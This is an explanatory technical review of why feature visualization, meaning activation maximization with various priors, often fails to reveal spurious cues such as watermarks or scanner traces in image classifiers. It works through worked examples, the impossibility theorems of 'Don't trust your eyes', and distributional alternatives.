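# Limits of feature visualization for detecting spurious correlations in neural classifiers

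## What feature visualization is and how it could reveal a spurious cue

Feature visualization is a family of methods for inspecting a trained neural network. A computer synthesizes an image that strongly activates one chosen part of the network, and a person studies the image to work out what that part responds to. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. One hope has been that if a classifier has learned a spurious cue, the synthesized image will show it.

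In the best-known case, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesized images for several classes, including "dumbbell", and published them in *Inceptionism*, a June post on Google's research blog. The dumbbells appeared with a weightlifter's arm attached. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had failed to separate the dumbbell from the person lifting it, and they guessed that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm. The post reports no count of the photographs and no test of how the network scores a dumbbell lying on the floor. The images therefore gave a reason to check the training photographs but did not establish what was in them.

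### Spurious features and reliance

A spurious feature, or spurious cue, is something in the input that correlates with a class in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. An arm is a spurious feature of the class "dumbbell", while the bar and the weights are core features because they are part of what defines it. Singla and Feizi (2021) make nearly the same distinction in *Salient ImageNet*, and give fingers as a spurious feature of the class "band aid". The pixels alone do not determine whether a feature is core or spurious. Someone who knows the subject has to decide, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

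A spurious cue in the training data does harm only if the classifier relies on it, meaning that adding or removing the cue, with all else unchanged, changes the classifier's output. To measure reliance, Adebayo and colleagues take images that lack the cue and that the classifier does not assign to the class the cue accompanied in training. They add the cue and calculate the share of predictions that flip to that class. They can change the cue alone because they use planted cues, which experimenters put into the training data themselves, such as a hospital tag pasted onto the hand X-rays of one age group. They call a model "spurious" if the share of flips exceeds 0.85 and "normal" if it stays below 0.1 for every cue and class.

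Cues that nobody planted are harder to identify. Singla and Feizi describe a network trained to tell camels from cows. Most of the training photographs of cows showed green pasture, and the network failed on cows standing on sandy beaches.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 17,587 hip radiographs. It reached an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random fracture image above a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing. The researchers then chose fracture-free test images from patients who resembled those with fractures. Matching on age and sex lowered the AUC only to 0.76. Also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of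 the order, lowered it to 0.52, no better than chance. A separate classifier identified the scanner model from the same image features with an AUC of 1.00.

Adebayo and colleagues cite this as a network that relied on the scanner type, but the experiment does not show that, because Badgeley and colleagues balanced the scanner together with other variables and did not vary it alone. Not every hip X-ray model shows the same dependence. When they repeated the test on a second model, built by Gale and colleagues, the AUC was 0.99 on both random and fully matched test images. That model had more fractures to learn from (12% of its images, compared with 3%), and a first network cropped each radiograph to the hip joint, which may have removed some of the traces that hospitals leave near the edge.

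### Layers, units and logits

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer below and computes new ones, called its activations. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe networks of 10 to 30 layers in which the first layer might respond to edges and corners, the middle layers to parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. A unit is the part of the network that someone chooses to visualize. It can be one neuron, one channel (the same neuron repeated at every position in the image), or a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted mix of neurons).

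The penultimate layer comes just before the class scores. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, it has 2,048 neurons. Write their activations as r₁, r₂ and so on. The score for class c, its logit, is then a weighted sum:

S_c = w_c1·r₁ + w_c2·r₂ + … + b_c

Each class's logit is computed from a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Any cue that changes a class's logit must therefore change at least one penultimate activation with a non-zero weight for that class. In principle, these activations always contain evidence that the classifier relies on the cue, although the effect may be spread over many neurons and small in each.

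### Activation maximization step by step

The optimization behind most feature visualization goes by the name of activation maximization. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, hoping, in words that *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) quotes, to understand "the nature of the functions learned by the network". Let f(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on image x, and R(x) a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The aim is an image x that makes f(x) − R(x) as large as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the usual way to get there:

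1. Choose a unit and freeze the network's weights. Training changes the weights to suit the images; here only the image changes.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random. A pattern that excites the unit only at one exact position then stops paying off.
4. Compute the gradient of f, which gives for every pixel how the activation would respond to a small change in that pixel, and the gradient of R.
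5. Move the image a small step up the gradient of f and down the gradient of R: x_new = x + ε₁·∂f/∂x − ε₂·∂R/∂x, where ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop once the activation passes a threshold or a set number of steps has run.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5%. They adjusted the image's spatial frequencies rather than its pixels, which reduces fine-grained noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also adjust frequencies and apply the same three kinds of random change, but use 1,000 steps.

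To visualize a whole class, researchers usually maximize its logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) chose the logit over the probability because an image can raise the probability of "dumbbell" by lowering the scores of all the other classes, without looking any more like a dumbbell. They also tried maximizing the probability and got poor images. Olah and colleagues had the same experience, but suggest that the reason may be that optimizing through the softmax is harder.

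Feature visualization works well in the simple case of a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x + b. Suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, the penalty Simonyan and colleagues used. Setting the gradient to zero gives w − 2λx = 0, so the best image is x = w/(2λ), which is a scaled picture of the weights. If the classifier puts heavy weight on a corner where a watermark sits, the watermark appears in the image. This is not guaranteed in deep networks, because their activations have many local peaks and the ascent climbs only one of them. Runs from different noise images often end up looking alike.

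Without the penalty and the random shifts, the method still finds images that strongly activate the unit, but people can no longer interpret them. Nguyen and colleagues maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early classifier trained on ImageNet (a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The network classified the resulting image as a bell pepper, though it looks like coloured static to a person. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer.

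A prior is anything that steers the search back towards natural-looking images. Priors range from a smoothness penalty to a generative prior, which limits the search to images that a trained image generator can make. The choice of prior therefore partly determines what a viewer can see.

### Why not just look at photographs?

Another way to study a unit, which takes less computation, is to run a dataset through the network and collect the real images that excite the unit most, called its dataset examples. These can fail to distinguish a spurious cue from the object it appears with. If the top photographs show birds on branches, Nguyen and colleagues note, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. Synthesizing an image could in principle settle the question, because the optimization should add a branch only if the branch raises the activation. Olah and colleagues'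 main argument for optimization is that it separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. They concede that a dataset has the advantage of containing images that excite the unit strongly, moderately and hardly at all, whereas optimization generally yields a single extreme example.

In feature attribution, by contrast, an attribution map, or saliency map, marks which parts of a particular input mattered for the output. Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps from the same gradient that activation maximization uses, but they calculated it only once, at a real photograph, and did not alter the photograph. For the linear classifier above, that gradient is w for every photograph, so the map and the visualization carry the same information. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, and a map can highlight a watermark only if the input image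 has one. Feature visualization does not need such an image, which makes it attractive when nobody knows what the cue might be.

For example, Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on ImageNet photographs with the colour channels swapped, imitating a software bug that accuracy figures and attribution maps might well miss. The synthesized images had the swapped colours too. This result is encouraging, but the test was about as easy as such a test can be, since the fault affected every training image and the researchers knew what to look for.

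### What has to go right

A synthesized image can expose a cue only if four conditions hold. If any one fails, the image can show no sign of the cue even though the classifier relies on it.

1. Someone chose the right unit. A cue may act through a few of the 2,048 penultimate neurons in ResNet-50 and leave the rest untouched. Visualizing the logit covers them all at once, but then the cue competes for space with everything else that raises the score.
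2. The optimum contains the cue. A cue can tip the decision on ordinary photographs and still be missing from the one image where the ascent stops. Units often respond to several unrelated things (Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit that responds to both people and lions), and a single image may show only one of them. A cue that counts against a class has no reason to appear in an image that maximizes that class's score.
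3. The prior can draw the cue. Smoothness penalties suppress real edges along with the noise, and an image generator may be unable to produce the cue at all. If a scanner's trace lies in the fine grain of an X-ray, a smoothness penalty works directly against showing it.
4. The viewer recognizes the cue as spurious. Everyone knows that an arm is not part of a dumbbell. Few people would know the signature of a scanner if they saw it. In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that people whom they had not told about a possible cue failed to detect reliance on it. They tested other kinds of explanation, attribution maps among them, and not feature visualization, but the difficulty of spotting something unfamiliar is hardly peculiar to those.

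Even if all four conditions hold and the viewer sees an arm, this does not establish that the classifier relies on it. The arm may come partly from the prior, a possibility Nguyen and colleagues raise for strong priors in general. A feature that contributes to an extreme activation in a synthetic image may also make no difference in a real photograph. Establishing reliance requires changing real inputs and observing how the output responds.

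Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no bird in them. So they used Photoshop to erase the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the caption still mentioned a bird. This is good evidence that the caption did not depend on the bird, but weaker evidence that it depended on the branch, because anything else left in the photograph could have prompted the same words. Erasing only the branch would have tested the branch's role directly.

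## Mathematical results: what a maximum says about the rest of a function

Even if the ascent always found the true maximum and the prior hid nothing, feature visualization would show only the input at which a function peaks. Functions that peak at the same input can differ almost everywhere else. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues turned this observation into theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024).

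### What the theorems assume and prove

Let f be the function that a unit computes, with its inputs and output scaled to between 0 and 1. The paper models a visualization as the inputs x_min and x_max, where f is lowest and highest, and the values f_min and f_max at those inputs. This model favors the method, since a real ascent may never reach the highest point.

In this theory, understanding f means being able to predict f(x) for a new input x. The viewer may use any rule to turn the four items into predictions, and the paper calls this rule a decoder. A decoder could be a trained person's judgment or a second neural network. Geirhos and colleagues concede that other people may mean something else by understanding. But the definition fits spurious cues well, because a classifier relies on a cue when the cue affects its output.

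Some prediction is always possible. Every value of f lies between f_min and f_max, so a viewer who always guesses the halfway point, m = (f_min + f_max)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. This is Proposition 1:

max over x of |f(x) − m| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The guess makes no use of the two images. By Theorem 1, using them cannot improve the guarantee, even if the viewer knows that f is a neural network. For any decoder and any f, some function f′ of the same kind has the same four items as f, and the decoder's prediction g for it satisfies

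max over x of |f′(x) − g(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

The proof is easiest to follow with a single input number. Suppose f has its minimum, 0, at x = 0 and its maximum, 1, at x = 1. Let A be a function that stays at 0 up to x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. Let B climb steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. A and B have the same four items, but at x = 0.5 A is 0 and B is 1. A viewer who has only the four items must make the same prediction for both, so the prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat stretches of A and B leave their extremes tied with neighbouring points. A slight tilt breaks the ties and barely narrows the gap.)

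Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Unless f is constant, every decoder gets this wrong at some input for some f′ with the same four items as f. A and B show why, because they lie on opposite sides of 0.5 for every x between 0.25 and 0.75.

With steeper functions, the problem affects far more than one input. If A starts climbing only at x = 0.99 and B has finished climbing by x = 0.01, they fall on opposite sides for 99% of inputs. The viewer is then about as accurate as a coin toss on at least one of them.

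### Which functions escape

Geirhos and colleagues analyzed ten classes of function, each representing something the viewer might already know about f. In the table below, "no" means that for nearly every f in the class, another function in the class has the same visualization and is one on which the decoder fails. "Yes" means that the decoder can perfectly predict the output of every function in the class on every input.

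| What the viewer knows about f | Can the viewer predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can the viewer tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to fit some data | No | No |
| Its output changes by at most L per unit of input, with L known | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) | No | No |
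| It is monotonic (never falls, or never rises, as the inputs grow) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line joining two of its points) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Knowing that f is a neural network does not help because A and B consist of straight pieces, and a large enough network can reproduce any such function exactly. Knowing that f is convex barely helps, since no decoder can beat the halfway guess by more than a tiny amount. A convex function can follow the straight line from minimum to maximum, or it can stay at the minimum until just before the end and then rise sharply, and these two possibilities differ by almost the full range. For convex functions the paper proves only that the error can reach a quarter of the range,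 which leaves open whether a decoder could beat the halfway guess by more.

The two classes with a plain "yes" are of little practical use. A constant function has f_min = f_max, so nothing remains to predict. An affine function of one input is a straight line, which two points determine, but an ImageNet classifier typically takes 150,528 input numbers rather than one.

The exception for small L arises because L, a Lipschitz constant, limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. In the example with the minimum at x = 0 and the maximum at x = 1, L = 1 forces f to be the straight line between them, so the viewer knows the whole function. With L = 1.2, the viewer can still tell whether f(x) is above or below 0.5 for every x below about 0.42 or above about 0.58. At L = 2, A and B both become possible again. The negative result holds whenever L is at least twice the average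 slope between the two extremes.

To use this exception, a viewer would have to know L for a real network. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, point out that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, so no known method stays feasible as networks grow. They instead computed a lower bound, the steepest slope at any sampled image, and an upper bound, the product of the largest stretch of each layer. For ResNet-50, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound.

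Khromov and Singh present good evidence that the true value near real images is close to the lower bound. But the viewer needs an upper bound that also holds far from real images, where synthesized images tend to lie. Ordinary training makes this problem worse. In a small fully connected network, it raised the lower bound 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold.

### An object and a watermark

Let o and w, each from 0 to 1, be the strength of an object and a watermark in an image. One classifier scores the class as 0.9o + 0.1w, and another scores it as 0.1o + 0.9w. Both scores have a minimum of 0 at o = w = 0 and a maximum of 1 at o = w = 1. The two classifiers therefore have the same visualization, with the object and the watermark both at full strength. For an image with only the watermark, at full strength, the first classifier's score is 0.1 and the second's is 0.9.

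*Don't trust your eyes* acknowledges that regularization could make affine functions predictable, and a penalty does help here. Subtracting 0.5(o² + w²) from each score moves the optimum to (0.9, 0.1) for the first classifier and (0.1, 0.9) for the second. The picture now shows the weights, as it did for the linear classifier with a penalty on its pixels.

The penalty does not help the viewer if the score is max(o, w), the larger of the two strengths. Suppose the ascent starts from noise with o = 0.3 and w = 0.2. Only the larger strength affects the score, so the gradient raises o but not w, and the penalty then removes the remaining watermark. The finished picture shows only the object, although the watermark alone would also score 1. Trying again can reveal the watermark, because a start with w above o ends in a picture of it.

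With a small change to the score, running the ascent from different starts also fails to reveal the watermark. Let the score be o + 0.9w(1 − o). The watermark alone scores 0.9, but it adds nothing once the object is at full strength. Raising o always raises the score, so with a slight penalty the ascent reaches o = 1 from any start and then fades the watermark out, leaving only the object. A classifier that scores o and ignores the watermark produces the same picture from every start.

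### From worst cases to trained networks

These results concern the worst case. Every decoder fails on some function, but the particular network a viewer is examining need not be that function. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are too simple to dismiss as contrivances that training would never find. This shows that training could produce such functions, but not how often training on photographs does. They leave that question open because answering it would require knowing which functions training tends to produce. Their class of trained networks does not answer it either, because the class contains any network that fits some distribution of data as well as possible, and the proof uses data invented to suit A and B.

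The theorems therefore do not rule out people predicting a given network better than chance. A viewer's habits of interpretation may happen to suit the functions that networks learn from photographs, but the viewer cannot tell beforehand whether they suit a particular unit.

*Feature Purification* (2020), which models training, offers an explanation for why visualizations of adversarially robust networks look more meaningful than those of ordinary ones. It proposes that ordinary training leaves each feature mixed with many visually meaningless components, which robust training removes. This is a reason to expect a more readable picture of the maximum, but it does not address how the network responds far from the maximum.

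Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that units which behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, they measured how sharply the ascent turned from one step to the next and compared this with how well people had interpreted the same units in an earlier experiment. Units with sharper turns at the start tended to be interpreted less well (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation weakened when they included later steps, and another measure of straightness, the distance of the ascent from a straight line, showed almost no correlation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

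More telling is how much of a trained unit's work happens away from its peak. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. They then added up the sizes of the changes and asked what share came from the images that excite the channel most:

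| Images that excite the channel most | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The images that excite a unit most strongly matter more per image than the rest, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. The measure adds up absolute changes, so many tiny effects can outweigh a few large ones. Some of the weaker responses may be to fainter versions of the same thing, but not all are. For example, one unit in the last stage of the network responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a picture of its maximum would not reveal its response to the animals.

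### More visualizations, and real photographs

Making several visualizations helps if the cue has its own peak, as the watermark does in max(o, w), but not for o + 0.9w(1 − o), where every ascent leads to the same peak. A diversity term, which rewards images for differing from one another, may reveal more. But the argument of *Don't trust your eyes* extends to any fixed number of peaks. Two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently, even close to those maxima.

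The argument covers dataset examples as well, as long as the viewer looks only at the top few. Photographs chosen at random are another matter, because they sample the whole range of a unit's behaviour. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove what such a sample can guarantee. Take a list of candidate concepts, such as "dog" or "snow", and treat the unit as either on or off. For each concept, count how often the unit is on when the concept is present and off when it is absent. With n random images and a list of K concepts, the measured agreement is within

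r = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

of the true agreement for every concept at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.01. The concept that scores best in the sample is then within about 0.02 of the best on the list.

Unlike a maximum, this gives a guarantee about a black box, but it is useful for a spurious cue only if the cue is on the list and common enough. If a watermark appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, the same reasoning estimates how often the unit responds to watermarked images only to within about 0.33.

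Most importantly, the guarantee holds only for the kind of images sampled. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray unit that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings. If the markings and the opacity nearly always occur together in the sample, both concepts will agree with the unit about equally well. The sample then cannot distinguish 0.9o + 0.1w from 0.1o + 0.9w any better than the visualization did. Images with the watermark and without the object would distinguish them, but a spurious correlation makes such images rare.

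### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is best used to explore and to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. They advise always combining it with other methods, such as dataset examples.

A short calculation supports treating a cue that appears in the picture differently from one that does not. Let x* be the image that maximizes f(x) − R(x), where R is the penalty, and let x′ be the same image with the watermark erased. Since x* is the best image,

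f(x*) − f(x′) ≥ R(x*) − R(x′)

If the image is a true optimum and erasing the watermark lowers the penalty, erasing it must also lower the activation by at least as much. A visible watermark is therefore worth testing on real photographs. The inference fails if the prior favours the watermark, because erasing it then raises the penalty.

If the watermark is missing from x*, the same reasoning shows that adding it would raise the activation by no more than it raises the penalty. But this applies only to x*, which already has everything else the unit responds to. Suppose the activation is o + 0.9w(1 − o), where o and w are 1 if the object and the watermark are present and 0 if they are absent. Adding the watermark to x*, which contains the object, doesn't change the activation, but adding it to an image without the object raises the activation by 0.9. A clean visualization is therefore poor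 evidence that a classifier ignores a cue.

Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations no longer match its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against relying on visualizations to audit a network that somebody else trained. To get guarantees, they suggest either moving away from activation maximization or building networks whose structure rules out functions like A and B.

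## How priors and image generators change what can appear

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues assume a search over every possible image. In practice, an unrestricted search produces noisy images, so people add a prior, and part of the resulting image comes from that prior.

### Noise without a prior

*Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. When the gradient is computed backwards through such a layer, some pixels receive larger values than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. Each step of the ascent adds a little of this pattern to the image. After enough steps, something of what the unit detects in photographs also tends to appear, but the noise dominates.

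Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, found the same problem in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images rather than classifying them. For every channel they tried, the ascent ended in high-frequency noise unless it started from an image that already looked plausible. Even with such a start, one channel produced butterfly shapes at one stage of image generation but only noise at two others. The ascent had still worked, raising the channel's activation to 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5 in normal use.

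Some of this noise may reflect patterns the classifier uses, since it can learn any pattern that predicts the class, including one too fine or faint for people to see. If a scanner leaves such a pattern in its images, nobody could tell it from the checkerboards in an unrestricted visualization.

*Feature Visualization* arranges priors on a spectrum, with no prior at one end and dataset examples at the other. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations, but the images are less connected to the inputs the network receives in use. Strong priors produce more realistic images but may reintroduce the misleading correlations.

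A penalty is also a prior in the statistical sense, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out. Let s(x) be the unit's activation and λ the weight of the penalty R(x). The image that maximizes s(x) − λR(x) is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor does not depend on the network. It is an assumption about which images are likely, and using a smoothness penalty amounts to assuming that smooth images are more likely.

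### Smoothness penalties and random transformations

A linear classifier shows how much this assumption can hide. Break the image into waves, and let x_k be the strength of the wave with k cycles across the image and w_k the weight the classifier gives it. Suppose the penalty on each wave is λk²x_k², so that fine waves cost more. Setting the gradient to zero gives

x_k = w_k / (2λk²)

If the classifier gives equal weight to an object's outline, at 4 cycles, and a scanner's trace, at 40, the trace appears 100 times fainter. When the outline spans all 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image, the trace spans fewer than three, and no viewer will notice it.

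The penalty also suppresses small lettering and the thin edges of a watermark, while a large, soft logo remains visible. Blurring the image after each step has much the same effect. *Feature Visualization* reports a slight improvement from a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its strong edges. This filter should help preserve bold lettering but do little for faint grain.

Random transformations affect cues that depend on position. If a linear unit responds to stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, and each optimization step shifts the image sideways by anything from −16 to 16 pixels with equal probability, the unit's average response to the stripes falls to 3% of its original value. For a pattern that repeats every 112 pixels, the response falls only to 86%. Shifts don't weaken the response of a unit that detects stripes anywhere in the image. But a scanner's trace or a hospital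 tag may be in the same place in every training image, and the network may have learned its position along with its pattern. Rotation moves the corners most, and tags and watermarks are often there. Rotating a 224-pixel image by 5 degrees moves its corners by about 14 pixels but doesn't move its centre.

A prior can also remove a misleading picture. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's experiments, the visualization of one feature first looked like a muddy texture. With stronger random transformations and a penalty that kept the image's internal code close to its usual range, it became a clean, cable-like shape that agreed with the feature's dataset examples. They suggest such regularization helps the optimization escape uninterpretable peaks.

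That may be right, but they chose settings by eye and kept whatever looked better. If the feature had responded to a muddy texture that happens to appear with cables, the same procedure could have produced the same clean cable, and the dataset examples would still have matched it.

### Fourier images, pattern networks and MACO

Instead of penalizing images, one can change the variables that gradient ascent adjusts. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) gives several reasons why this changes the result even though the objective stays the same. The two most relevant here are that some local maxima become easier to reach than others and that some parameterizations cannot produce every image.

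The Fourier parameterization in *Feature Visualization* changes which peaks are easy to reach. The strength of the waves in photographs falls roughly as 1/k, so the method rescales them to have equal typical strength: it adjusts u_k, where x_k = u_k/k. The gradient for u_k is then 1/k times the gradient for x_k, and a step in u_k moves x_k by only 1/k as much. In plain gradient ascent a wave therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/k², and the scanner's trace at 40 cycles grows 100 times more slowly than the outline at 4. (Adam, the optimizer that *Feature Visualization* used, evens out the step sizes and cuts the gap to about ten.)

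The smoothness penalty lowered the trace's final height. The Fourier parameterization only delays the trace, which would reach its full height with unlimited steps. But *Feature Visualization* found that results kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the published images come from ascents that stopped before they finished, and a fine cue may be missing for that reason.

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, restricts what an image can contain. The ascent adjusts the network's weights, and neighbouring pixels tend to get similar colours. Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, describe the images as overly smooth and lacking in fine detail, and extended the design to produce more of it. Deeper CPPNs also draw finer detail. A shallow one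 can draw patches of colour and broad shapes but may be unable to draw small lettering or grain, however strongly the unit responds to them. The choice between Fourier images and CPPNs affected the results of tests with trojans, which are planted links between a trigger and a wrong class.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its contrast) and a phase (the position of its crests). MACO holds the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and lets gradient ascent change only the phases. This keeps fine noise from dominating the image, because the fine waves cannot gain contrast.

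*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) says that holding Fourier magnitudes constant keeps the images in the space of natural images. That overstates the constraint, because an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like cloudy texture. MACO constrains images much less than an image generator does, which may help in finding cues. It can draw a small, sharp mark, because such a mark depends largely on the phases. A regular grid or a set of scanner stripes is harder, because its contrast is concentrated in a few frequencies whose magnitudes MACO fixes at levels typical of natural images.

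Fixed magnitudes also force every picture to contain a natural amount of fine detail, even if that detail does not affect the unit's activation. MACO provides a map of which parts of the picture mattered, which should help a viewer discount the rest. But the pictures do not make all networks equally easy to interpret. *Unlocking Feature Visualization* reports experiments with people in which a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) was harder to interpret than ResNet-50 or the older VGG16.

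Zhou and colleagues group MACO with VITAL, a 2025 method by Gorgun, Schiele and Fischer based on distribution alignment. Both methods still search for an extreme image under a constraint, so neither reveals a cue that is absent from that image.

### Searching only what a generator can draw

A generative prior is stronger than any of these. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a code y, a list of numbers, into an image G(y). The ascent changes the code and leaves the generator alone:

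maximize s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005

The results looked far more like photographs than earlier visualizations did. But if no code makes G draw a watermark, no watermark can appear.

The generator's training further limits which images it can produce. It was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, so it produces the same image for any two photographs with the same activations in that layer. If the classifier under study relies on a faint watermark that CaffeNet discards before that layer, changing the code cannot add or remove the watermark. Nguyen and colleagues also limited each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs, which improved the images substantially but excluded cues that require values outside that range.

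When they visualized neurons inside CaffeNet, they found that the generator rendered the faces of people and animals badly, although it usually worked better than an older method with hand-designed priors. This weakness matters when looking for spurious cues, because people often appear in photographs of objects they use.

The generator also worked less well on networks that differed more from CaffeNet. It produced good images for a network with the same architecture trained to recognize 205 kinds of places. Image quality was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for ResNet, though both were trained on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be because these networks differ from CaffeNet, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. An unclear image may therefore reflect the method more than the unit.

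They tried many random settings for the search and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its picture was. Choosing settings for recognizability is therefore separate from choosing them for high activation, and it makes cues that people do not recognize less likely to appear.

### The tilted distribution

Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a whole distribution of images, which makes it possible to calculate how often a cue should appear. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images. They look for a distribution q whose average activation is at least m and which otherwise departs from p as little as possible. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

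KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x)/p(x) )

It is zero if q and p are the same and infinite if q includes an image to which p gives probability zero. The best q turns out to be the tilted distribution

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to one and β ≥ 0 sets how strongly activation counts. To see why, take any distribution q and write out its divergence from q_β:

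KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β · (average of s under q) + log Z(β)

A divergence is never negative. So if the average of s under q is at least m,

KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z(β)

If we choose β so that the average activation under q_β is exactly m, then q_β reaches this lower bound, and no distribution with an average activation of at least m can be closer to p. Raising β raises the average activation unless all the remaining images have the same activation. If natural images already average m or more, β is zero and q_β equals p.

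The formula can be applied to a rare watermark. Suppose images of the object have probability 0.01 and activation 4, and images of the watermark have probability 0.00001 and activation 6. The unit prefers the watermark, but the watermark is a thousand times rarer. The ratio of watermark images to object images under q_β is

0.001 · exp(2β)

At β = 1, the ratio is about 0.007, or one watermark image for every 135 object images. Someone who looks at four images has a 3% chance of seeing the watermark, and needs to look at about 400 for a 95% chance. Watermark and object images become equally common only at β ≈ 3.45.

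Raising β further does not always help, because a high β favors noise even more than the watermark. If noise images have a total probability of 10⁻³⁰ and activation 20, they overtake the watermark images at β ≈ 4.11, so watermark images are the most common of the three only between β ≈ 3.45 and 4.11. If noise instead has activation 30, it overtakes the object images at β ≈ 2.48, before the watermark images do, and no value of β makes watermark images the most common.

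If the generator gives the watermark probability zero, the watermark won't appear at any β, because zero times exp(βs) is zero. A tiny probability is hardly better. If it were 10⁻¹² instead of 0.00001, the watermark would become as likely as the object only at β ≈ 11.5, well above the β at which noise dominates.

### EnergyDPS and the biases of other methods

Zhou and colleagues use the tilted distribution to classify what goes wrong in other methods:

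| Method | Biases that Zhou and colleagues identify |
|---|---|
| Activation maximization, including MACO and VITAL | The extreme image can be unlike the images that typically excite the unit, and the penalty leaves its own marks on it |
| Searching a dataset for the top photographs | Many of the chosen photographs lie just above the cutoff, so a small change in the cutoff can replace them. The selection also departs further from natural images than q_β does at the same average activation |
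| Steering a generator with a text prompt (DiffExplainer and DEXTER) | The pictures can vary only in ways that a prompt can express |

In a test on a toy distribution over points in a plane, with an average score of 7, the points chosen by a cutoff were farther from the original distribution than those from the tilted distribution. The distances were 0.62 and 0.51, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

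Whether this is a fault depends on what the viewer wants. A method that stays close to natural images will rarely show features that are rare in them, and a spurious cue may well be one of those features. In the watermark example, a collection of 1.3 million photographs with the same proportions as p would contain about 13 watermark images. These have the highest activation, so they would fill the top four places, while the tilted distribution at β = 1 would almost never show one.

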